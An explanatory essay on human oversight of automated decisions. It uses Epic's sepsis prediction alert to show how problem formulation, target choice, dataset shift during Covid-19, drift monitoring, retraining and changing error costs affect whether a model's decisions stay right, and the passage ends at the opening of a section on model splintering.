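# Human oversight of machine decisions when the problem itself changes

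## From a wider situation to a problem a machine can solve

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person is responsible for checking the system's decisions and has the power to correct or stop it. Doctors oversee alarms that flag patients at risk, loan officers oversee credit scores, and programmers oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step with software tools. Each of these systems works on a problem that somebody defined beforehand by deciding which facts the system would receive, what it could do and what would count as doing well. The world around that problem is larger and keeps changing, so an overseer has to ask whether the system's answer is right and whether the problem it solves is still the right one.

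A hospital alarm for sepsis shows how the wider situation can differ from the problem a machine solves. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to a government figure cited in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's hospital system. Treatment has to start early, but doctors are often unsure whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing and can be certain only afterwards. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released a program that computes a risk score from each inpatient's electronic record every 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals turned on the program, which alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

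### Inputs, target, actions and objective

The situation at a bedside includes everything that affects what to do next, such as the patient's temperature, the colour of their skin, what their daughter mentions about last week, how many nurses are on shift and which infections are going round the town. No program receives all of this. Problem formulation is the work of reducing the situation to something a machine can solve, and the term also covers the result. *AI Thinking* (Newman-Griffis, 2024) describes the work as mapping an application onto a known type of task with established methods. One such type is predicting a yes-or-no outcome from recorded measurements, and a sepsis alert fits it once somebody has filled in the table below.

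| Symbol | Meaning | In the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, inputs | the information the system receives and uses | entries in the patient's electronic record, antibiotic orders among them |
| *y*, target | the measurable quantity the system predicts, standing in for what people care about | whether the hospital's records will show sepsis |
| *a*, actions | the things the system can do | alert the staff, or stay silent |
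| *u*, objective | the score for each action, given how things turn out | the worth of an early catch, set against the cost of a needless alert |
| *c*, context | conditions that the formulation takes as fixed and does not represent | how doctors order tests, how the hospital bills, which diseases are about |

From there the decision is arithmetic. For each action, the system averages the objective over the possible values of the target, weighting each value by its probability given the inputs. It then takes the action with the highest average:

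*a*\*(*x*) = argmax over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *y*) | *x* ]

Suppose a hospital scores catching sepsis early as 9 points, a needless alert as −1 and no alert as 0. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is *p*, an alert scores 9*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero whenever *p* is above 0.10. A patient with a 12% probability therefore triggers an alert. If the ward becomes so short of staff that the hospital scores a needless alert as −3, the break-even point rises to 0.25, and the same patient, with the same blood tests and probability, no longer triggers an alert.

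A hospital can choose such numbers without writing them down. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operations committee at the University of Michigan picked the score at which Epic's alert would fire, 6 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the scores track the real risk, picking a threshold amounts to deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if no one on the committee thinks of it that way.

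The formula leaves out the context *c*, although both the probability of *y* and the worth of each outcome depend on it. The full expression would be E[ *u*(*a*, *y*, *c*) | *x*, *c* ]. Leaving *c* out amounts to assuming that it stays as it was when the developers built the system. This simplification is usually reasonable, but it fails when *c* changes, as it did for this alert when Covid-19 reached the wards. The calculation then doesn't reflect the change, because it has no term for *c*. A feature that affects the right decision but isn't represented in the inputs or the model is an unmodelled aspect of the situation.

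### Well-posed and well-structured problems

Mathematicians asked whether a problem was ready to be solved long before there were computers. *The well posed student* (Bellenot, 2014) dates the idea of a well-posed problem to Jacques Hadamard in 1902. In lectures at Columbia University in 1911, published as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915), he said that an equation from physics becomes a problem only when somebody adds further data, such as starting values or values along a boundary, and that the choice of data decides whether the problem is "correctly set". The equation for waves in a gas has exactly one solution if the data are the positions and speeds at the start. Laplace's equation, which governs the distribution of electric charge among other things, looks almost the same apart from a sign. With the same sort of data it generally has no solution, although it has exactly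 one if the data are values on a closed surface.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* gives the modern definition: for any data, a solution exists, is unique, and is stable. Stability means that for every margin ε, however small, there is a margin δ such that two sets of data closer together than δ have solutions closer together than ε. Hadamard argued for stability because measurements always contain small errors, and a calculation is meaningless in practice if an infinitesimal initial error completely changes the result.

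These conditions are demanding for a differential equation, but a sepsis score meets them easily. The first version of Epic's program was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a number in a fixed range. It gives one score for every record, and a slightly different blood count gives a slightly different score. The score could still predict the wrong thing, because Hadamard's three conditions cover only the step from data to solution, not whether the data and the unknown were well chosen for the purpose.

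Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, listed six marks of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the start, the goal and every state between them can be represented in a single space. Third, that space can also represent the possible moves. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge the solver may pick up on the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation.

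Almost no problem meets all the criteria for being well structured. Even chess has trouble with the first. The best move exists in principle, but no program could search far enough to find it, so programmers had their machines maximise an approximate measure of a good position, which is a different problem. Designing a house fails nearly all the criteria, because at the outset the architect has no definite test of a good house and no list of the materials and forms that might come up. Simon concluded that problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver.

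Simon saw no reason why a program could not work as the architect does, on one small, tidy sub-problem at a time while memory keeps supplying new requirements. He imagined a robot that keeps encountering features of its surroundings that have become relevant but are missing from its internal model. The robot revises the model each time, so it always faces a well-structured problem, though that problem keeps changing. But he also noted that a solver fits new information into the formats it already has, which tends to preserve the existing formulation. Unlike Simon's robot, the sepsis alert does not revise its own model. It recomputes a score three times an hour, but the list of inputs, the target and the threshold stay as people set them.

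*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes this as the usual division of labour, in which people simplify an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one for the machine. It adds that a solution to the simplified problem may not solve the full one. Here, a "well-posed" problem has stated inputs and a stated test of success, so that somebody can compute an answer and judge it. This sense is close to Simon's first mark and looser than Hadamard's definition.

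### How people choose the target

Practical guides tend to treat problem formulation as a frank conversation between managers and analysts before the technical work begins. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project in which formulation continued until the project stopped. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist inside a large American e-commerce company, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the study, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to dealers as "leads". Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

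Nobody had a definition of lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on the lead's salary, others on whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and concluded from this that a good lead is one who can get financing. But dealers approve loans by different rules, so the target became financing by a particular dealer, and the task became matching leads to dealers. The data scientists then looked for records of dealers' decisions and found too few, because most dealers had little reason to share them.

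The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in such decisions. US law prevented CarCorp from fetching exact scores without the applicant's consent, and CarCorp held only rough ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from different partners and overlapped. The business analysts offered a rule of thumb that a score above 500 greatly improves the chance of approval. This turned the matching problem into a sorting problem with two classes, above 500 and below. However, many records were in the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the line, and the models did little better than chance on them. Free tax data by postal area did not help, and the team decided against buying commercial data it could not try first. The project ended two months later.

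Each of these steps made sense on its own. CarCorp cared about quality as a way of keeping customers. The project used the ability to get financing as a proxy for quality, a dealer's decision as a proxy for that ability, and a credit score as a proxy for the dealer's decision. When the business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another, as though this last problem had been the problem all along. This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas picked because the reformulation was unusually visible, though they report similar dynamics in the company's other work.

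Interviews with people elsewhere support the same conclusion. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, how they had built targets for past models, and watched them work through an invented case. The targets were meant to capture things like the authenticity of a student's writing or a patient's need for care, which no database records. The data scientists mostly started from data they already had, rather than defining the concept first and then designing a test to measure it, as a textbook on measurement would recommend. The paper calls this bricolage, the French term for building something out of whatever is at hand.

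The interviewees wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it measures what people intend it to measure, as well as simple, predictable from the available inputs, portable to other settings and affordable. When a candidate failed on one of these five criteria, they might swap it for another, as CarCorp's team did, or combine several outcomes into a new target. Some gave up on a project when no candidate would do. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this approach, and point out that tinkering sometimes produces solutions nobody would have planned. Predictability is still an odd reason to choose a target, because a team that replaces the outcome it cares about with one it can predict will report a better score, but that score will only measure how well it predicts the new outcome.

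The objective is a choice, just as the target is. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that use predictions to decide how to spend financial aid. A university can give one needy student a $20,000 scholarship that covers full tuition. Or it can give $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collect the remaining $15,000 a year from each, or $240,000 in total over four years. A system that maximises revenue will select the second plan. If the university had instead asked for the most diverse intake that would graduate at a given rate, the same records would have led to different offers. Better predictions cannot determine which objective the university should choose.

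### Target specification bias

A target can go wrong even when every record behind it is correct. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, names the fault in his title. Target specification bias arises when the quantity that the labels in the data record differs from the quantity that the decision makers have in mind. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to reproduce.)

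His main example dates from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, belonged to a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The models predicted whether a patient would die. Caruana's neural network did this well, but a second program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a strange rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent these patients home without the care that had been saving them.

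The labels correctly recorded who died under the care each patient actually received, and that care depended on the patient's features. The doctors needed to know who would be likely to die if all patients received the same care. Tal calls this a counterfactual target because it concerns a situation that did not occur. With more or cleaner records of the same kind, the developers would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely. The reported accuracy would have looked excellent, because they would have measured it against the same labels.

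Correcting the target is harder than seeing what is wrong with it, because no record contains the outcome a patient would have had under different care. Anyone who wants to predict that outcome must add assumptions about what the treatment did. Whether the target is biased also depends on the decision it is used for. A manager who wants to forecast how many pneumonia patients will die next winter under the hospital's usual practice needs the actual outcomes, and the asthma rule is fine for that purpose.

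### How Epic defined sepsis, and what outside tests found

Epic's developers needed a label for sepsis in past hospital stays (405,000 of them, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News). They used billing codes, counting a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it that way. They set the time of onset as the moment when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both were available in any hospital's records. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at Michigan, explained the drawbacks to Malcom. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and the developers had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. An alarm is useful only for the cases that clinicians would otherwise miss or catch late.

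Singh and his colleagues tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and published the result in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Their main measure was discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan team found 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

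The alarm went off for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight people to find one case. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, gives the sensitivity in the Michigan test as 33%, so the alarm missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Healthcare IT News reported that Epic objected to the researchers' choice of a low threshold. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and raising it would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases. The figure of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

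Comparing 0.63 with Epic's own figures does not show how much of the shortfall came from the target, because the Michigan test changed both the hospital and the definition. Kamran and colleagues kept both fixed. Across 77,582 stays at Michigan, they varied only which of the alert's predictions they counted. Discrimination was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

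Part of that last drop is expected, because earlier predictions are based on less information. But the program's inputs included antibiotic orders, so the score can go up once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The higher score will often be right, but the doctor learns nothing from it. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. A test that counts every prediction made up to that point will therefore credit the alarm with much of what the doctors already knew.

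Epic has since changed the formulation, releasing a second version in 2022 with a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection together with failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis. They suggest that the old version suffered from its use of antibiotics as an input, from labels that were not clinical and from poor transfer between hospitals. Because the developers changed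 the model, the labels and the local tuning together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. False alarms remain common. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the old version.

Even a clinical definition is one choice among several. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently in a Massachusetts hospital group and scored the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions in official or scientific use.

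| Definition | Main use | Share of 198,494 encounters with sepsis | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Under one definition, 5,832 of these patients had sepsis, compared with 2,366 under another. The typical time of onset also varies, from under two hours after arrival to nearly six. A hospital that wants to satisfy its regulator and one that wants to treat infections sooner could reasonably choose different definitions, and they would then disagree about how good the alert is.

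### The right answer to the wrong problem

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a miss an error of the second kind. In a 1957 article on statistical consulting, A. W. Kimball described an error of the third kind, which is giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Consultants can easily make this error because a client arrives with a worry and the consultant has to turn it into something that a known method can handle. Passi and Barocas quote the statistician David Hand, who counted that step among the most difficult parts of statistical analysis. They add that data scientists often end up answering a different question from the one that prompted the work.

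Singh described the sepsis alert in nearly those terms. He told Malcom that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis"; the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. The published figures may well have been correct under Epic's definition. An overseer who asked only whether the alert gave right answers could have found those figures correct and approved the system.

To answer that first question, one sets aside some labelled records, runs the system on them and counts how often it agrees with the labels. This test cannot answer the second question, because the labels are part of what is in doubt. Police departments use arrest records as a stand-in for crime, and Passi and Barocas point out that if the same bias affects both the data used to build a model and the data used to test it, the test cannot reveal the resulting mistakes. The Michigan researchers could see that something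 was wrong with the sepsis alert because they applied their own definition of sepsis to the patients' records.

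## How a change of context alters which inputs matter

The first version of Epic's sepsis alert gave each input a fixed weight, as Dutta and colleagues note, so the same record would have produced the same score in 2018 and in 2020. But what a fever implies about a patient had changed, because it depends partly on which infections are circulating.

With *x* for the inputs, *y* for the target and *c* for the context, probability theory gives:

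P(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *c* of P(*y* | *x*, *c*) P(*c* | *x*)

The left-hand side is what a model learns from past records, for instance the share of patients with record *x* who turned out to have sepsis. P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is that share within one context, such as a flu outbreak, and P(*c* | *x*) is the share of patients with record *x* who belonged to that context. So the learned share is an average over whatever contexts the records covered. If the mix of contexts changes, that average is out of date, even if the share within each context stays the same.

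### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines it as a difference in the joint distribution of the inputs *x* and the outcome *y*, which is how often each combination of the two occurs. That distribution is the product of P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs, and P(*y* | *x*), the distribution of the outcome for given inputs. Either factor can change, and P(*y* | *x*) can change for two reasons that may need different fixes.

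In the simplest case, some inputs become more or less common, and only P(*x*) changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives the example of a city hospital that takes over rural practices and then admits a different mix of patients. A rule that was right for every sort of patient would still be right, but real models tend to be weakest on people who were rare in their data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from US census records whether a person has a job. When trained only on people aged 25 or under, it was correct for 66% of the general population. A model trained on more people, of all ages, was correct for 73%.

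The meaning of an input can also change. Hospitals test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and newer tests detect amounts too small for the older ones. Finlayson and colleagues note that doctors must then interpret a detectable level differently. A model trained on the older tests would still interpret it the old way. However, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, found no shift in their data after two Toronto hospitals switched to the more sensitive test. They did find shifts at another hospital when the number of two other blood tests changed.

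Finally, a variable that nobody recorded can become decisive. Cai and colleagues trained their job model on people in West Virginia, left out education, and applied the model in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. In the formula, education is the context *c*. A person with a given record and education might have the same chance of a job in either state, but P(*c* | *x*) differs because people with the same record tend to be more educated in Maryland.

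According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024), P(*y* | *x*) often changes in tabular data, such as health records, because of missing variables. It changes less often in image recognition, where people label the same picture in much the same way wherever it comes from.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a sepsis alert goes off for 100 patients in a week, and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 20%. A new virus then brings in another 100 feverish patients whose records trigger the alert, and 5 of them have bacterial sepsis. Now 25 of 200 alerts are right, so precision has fallen to 12.5%, even though the alert classifies the original patients exactly as before.

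The hospital should keep the alert for the original patients and turn it off for those with the virus. With the scores used earlier for the hospital's objective, 9 points for an early catch and −1 for a needless alert, an alert is worth an average of 9 × 0.20 − 0.80 = 1 point for an original patient and 9 × 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.5 points for a virus patient. A manager who looked only at the overall precision of 12.5% would keep the alert for everybody, because that is above the break-even point of 10%.

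Five in a hundred is a realistic figure for bacterial coinfection in Covid-19. Nori, Cowman and colleagues (2020), in *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients hospitalized*, found a bacterial or fungal infection alongside the virus in 152 (3.6%) of 4,267 patients admitted in New York that spring. The *SHEA statement on antibiotic stewardship in hospitals during public health emergencies* puts bacterial coinfection on arrival at 3.1% to 5.5%. The share may have been higher among patients who triggered a sepsis alert, since they were probably sicker than the average Covid patient.

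### The sepsis alert in spring 2020

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model as the pandemic arrived. They aligned records from 24 hospitals in four health systems by the date of the first Covid-19 case, used Michigan's threshold of 6 throughout, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital, per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
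|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first Covid case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported far too many alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said the number "felt untenable" in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first Covid patient.

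Part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, because people who come in for planned surgery seldom look septic. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the wards would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would come to 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. Reaching 21% took another 410 alerts a day, which must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whose records made them look sicker.

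It is uncertain whether the alerts were false or correct. Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, called them spurious and wrote that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Four months later, in the study of the 24 hospitals, Singh and his co-authors were more cautious. They had counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, and many may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care. They added that even correct alerts can disrupt a ward that has no staff to spare, and that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. Viruses can also cause sepsis, so an alert for a Covid patient with failing organs might be correct under one definition but a false alarm to a team looking for bacteria to treat.

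Antibiotic orders, one of the alert's inputs, may have made things worse. Before the pandemic, such an order usually meant a doctor suspected a bacterial infection. The SHEA statement cites studies in which 60% to 100% of Covid patients received antibiotics on arrival or soon after, although few had a bacterial infection. So an antibiotic order on a Covid ward was much weaker evidence of bacterial infection than it had been. A count of alerts cannot measure how much this contributed.

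Other hospitals had no surge during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on data from later years, up to 2021. Discrimination did not change significantly for any of the models. At a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the sepsis model flagged about 13% of patients every year. At a community hospital, the share flagged rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share of patients with sepsis was the same in both years. The rise began before Covid-19, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably happened because patients' records were getting longer.

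The community hospital also shows why discrimination is a poor warning sign. If everybody's score drifts upwards, more patients cross the threshold, but their ranking stays the same and so does the model's discrimination. Detecting this drift requires checking calibration, which is whether, for example, a tenth of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop the condition.

### Detecting a shift in use

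The model that Subasri and colleagues studied predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks, so no one can fully check today's predictions until then. They looked for a method that needs no outcomes, and tested whether the model's predictions for older and more recent patients could plausibly have come from the same distribution. They tried this on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they took the pandemic period as a whole, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a 14-day window that moved forward a day at a time. The yearly figures from the German hospitals could have hidden a surge as short as that.

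A change that a monitor detects may be harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two published programs that read chest X-rays, in ways that left every output practically identical. A monitor watching the internal numbers raised the alarm in all six trials and one watching the outputs in none, so an alarm alone does not prove that predictions have become worse. When the researchers distorted the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring them, the internal monitor raised the alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. The distortions were artificial, and neither program had met the researchers' own standard of accuracy on the undistorted images, so these percentages may not carry over to a hospital.

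*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor called D3M, which is meant to react only when performance deteriorates. People then decide how to respond, and might retrain the model, audit it more closely or run a replacement silently alongside it.

However, some shifts cannot be detected without outcomes. Suppose the virus patients in the worked example had replaced half of the original patients instead of adding to them, and their records looked the same. The ward would still get 100 alerts a week, but only 12 or 13 would be right. P(*x*) and the model's predictions would be unchanged. Only P(*y* | *x*) would be different, and measuring it requires cases with known outcomes.

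Once some of these are available, Cai and colleagues can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift. They first train a second program to guess, from the inputs alone, whether a person comes from the old data or the new. The people it finds hard to place are of a kind common to both, and the method gives them the most weight in a "shared" population. If R is the model's error rate for people with given inputs, the total rise in error splits into three parts:

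E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_shared[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new])

| Part of the rise in error | What a large value suggests | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old] | the new setting has more of the people the model always found hard | give such people more weight in the old data and refit |
| E_shared[R_new − R_old] | people with the same inputs now have different outcomes | collect new outcomes, or find a missing variable |
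| E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new] | the new setting has people who were rare or absent in the old data | collect data on them |

Reweighting can work well, and it doesn't require collecting new outcomes. When Cai and colleagues trained the job model on data that overrepresented young people but included every age, its accuracy in the general population was 69%. Reweighting the same data raised it to 80%.

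### What retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining on newer cases updates P(*y* | *x*) to match the current mix of contexts. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, tested how much this helps at an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then ran it on 455,496 visits from the following six years. Each day's predicted probabilities add up to a forecast of the beds needed. The forecast was almost exact on the training data but off by an average of 7.4 beds a day afterwards, even though discrimination rose slightly. Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds a day, with no significant difference between the two.

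Even with retraining, the bed forecasts got worse over the six years. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major Covid-19 wave. Each round of retraining used all the data since 2016, so a few months of new patterns had little influence compared with years of old ones. Subasri and colleagues had better results when they updated their model on the most recent 60 days, and only after their monitor had flagged a shift. This worked better than updating on a fixed timetable or leaving the model unchanged through the pandemic. But training for too long on recent cases made the model lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

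It is hard to adapt a model to a changed context without new outcomes. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive-care patients in Boston from 2008 to 2010 and applied them to patients from 2017 to 2019. Sepsis prediction suffered most. Its discrimination fell by 0.09, which meant about one more missed case in a group of 100 patients of whom 11 had sepsis. The researchers then tried methods designed to cope with such shifts. Some look for patterns that stay stable over time, and others also use new records without outcomes. None was reliably better than ordinary training on all the data up to 2016. Models trained on outcomes from 2017 to 2019 did better on most of the tasks.

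Recorded outcomes may be misleading once a system is in use. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient in time, the predicted harm may never happen, and the useful warning will look like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions. A model retrained on these records could learn that the patients whom doctors rescued were never in danger, the same mistake the pneumonia models made about patients with asthma.

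The same score can mean different things at different hospitals, even when the model is tuned to each hospital's own patients. Wong and colleagues' 2026 test of the second version of Epic's alert, which was tuned this way, covered four health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

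Retraining cannot separate patients whose recorded inputs are the same. In the worked example, if the virus patients' records matched those of the original patients, a perfectly retrained model would give all 200 a risk of 12.5%. That is the correct average, but it is too low for the original patients and too high for those with the virus, and it will be wrong even as an average when the virus recedes. If the hospital adds virus test results to the records, the model can learn a risk of 20% for the original patients and 5% for those with the virus.

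Statistical methods can partly make up for a missing variable. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) consider a population made up of hidden groups whose proportions change. They prove that, under certain conditions, one can work out the best predictor for the new mix without any new outcomes, provided the old data include suitable proxies, or stand-ins, for the hidden group. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) addresses the harder case in which different hidden groups can produce the same pattern in the proxy. Both methods rely on each group behaving as it did in the old data, and data collected before a virus existed contain no information about its effects.

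When Cai and colleagues added the missing variable, education, to the West Virginia data and fitted the model again, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%, even though they trained on no one from Maryland. They note that adding a variable is often cheaper than collecting enough data to train a new model for each place. Their method had shown that people with the same inputs had different outcomes in the two states, but it could not identify education as the reason. To do that, an analyst needs knowledge about the two states that is not in the data.

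## How a change of context alters which objective is appropriate

A decision can become wrong even though the prediction behind it is right. During a shortage of nurses, patients with the same records have the same risk of sepsis as before, so a model that estimated the risk correctly last month still does. But each needless alert now takes a nurse away from somebody who needs one. A new virus is a different kind of change, because it alters what a fever implies about a patient.

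### When the costs of errors change

Let *p* be a patient's probability of sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An alert is a mistake only if the patient does not have sepsis, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) C_FP. Silence is a mistake only if the patient does have sepsis, so its average cost is *p* C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) C_FP < *p* C_FN, which rearranges to:

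*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

For the hospital in the earlier example, where a miss costs 9, this gives the same thresholds as before: 0.10 when a false alarm costs 1, and 0.25 when staff are short and it costs 3. For a patient whose probability of sepsis is 0.15, the better decision changes:

| Staffing | Average cost of an alert | Average cost of silence | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | alert |
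| Short | 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 | 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 | stay silent |

If the hospital keeps its old threshold, it makes the wrong decision for every patient whose predicted probability is between 0.10 and 0.25. A monitor for dataset shift would not detect this, because the inputs, predictions and outcomes all have the same distributions as before. Retraining would produce the same probabilities.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the shortage also made missed cases three times as harmful, because patients who deteriorate have to wait longer for intensive care, the cost of a miss would rise to 27 and the threshold would return to 3/30, or 0.10. An overseer who knows only that the nurses are overstretched therefore can't tell whether the threshold should move.

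If responding to a correct alert takes as much scarce staff time as responding to a false alarm, every alert carries a penalty of 3 points and not alerting carries an expected penalty of 9*p*, so the threshold rises to 0.33. This is one way to justify the University of Michigan's decision to pause its alerts in April 2020, even if many of them were correct.

A change in costs is harder to handle when developers build the costs into the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves how to adjust the proportion of negative examples, here patients without sepsis, so that an ordinary learning method takes unequal costs into account. For instance, if developers keep only one in nine of the negative records, a program that flags everyone above 50% will behave as if its threshold were 10%. To move the threshold to 25%, they would have to keep one in three and retrain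 the program. Elkan also argues that such rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods. If the program reports a probability instead, the hospital can change the threshold without retraining.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Adjusting the penalties for errors works only while everybody agrees on what counts as a missed case. Before Covid-19, a hospital could usually treat "has sepsis" and "may need antibiotics for a bacterial infection" as the same thing, so it could assign 9 points to a missed case without saying which it meant. Covid could cause sepsis without a bacterial infection, so the hospital then had to specify.

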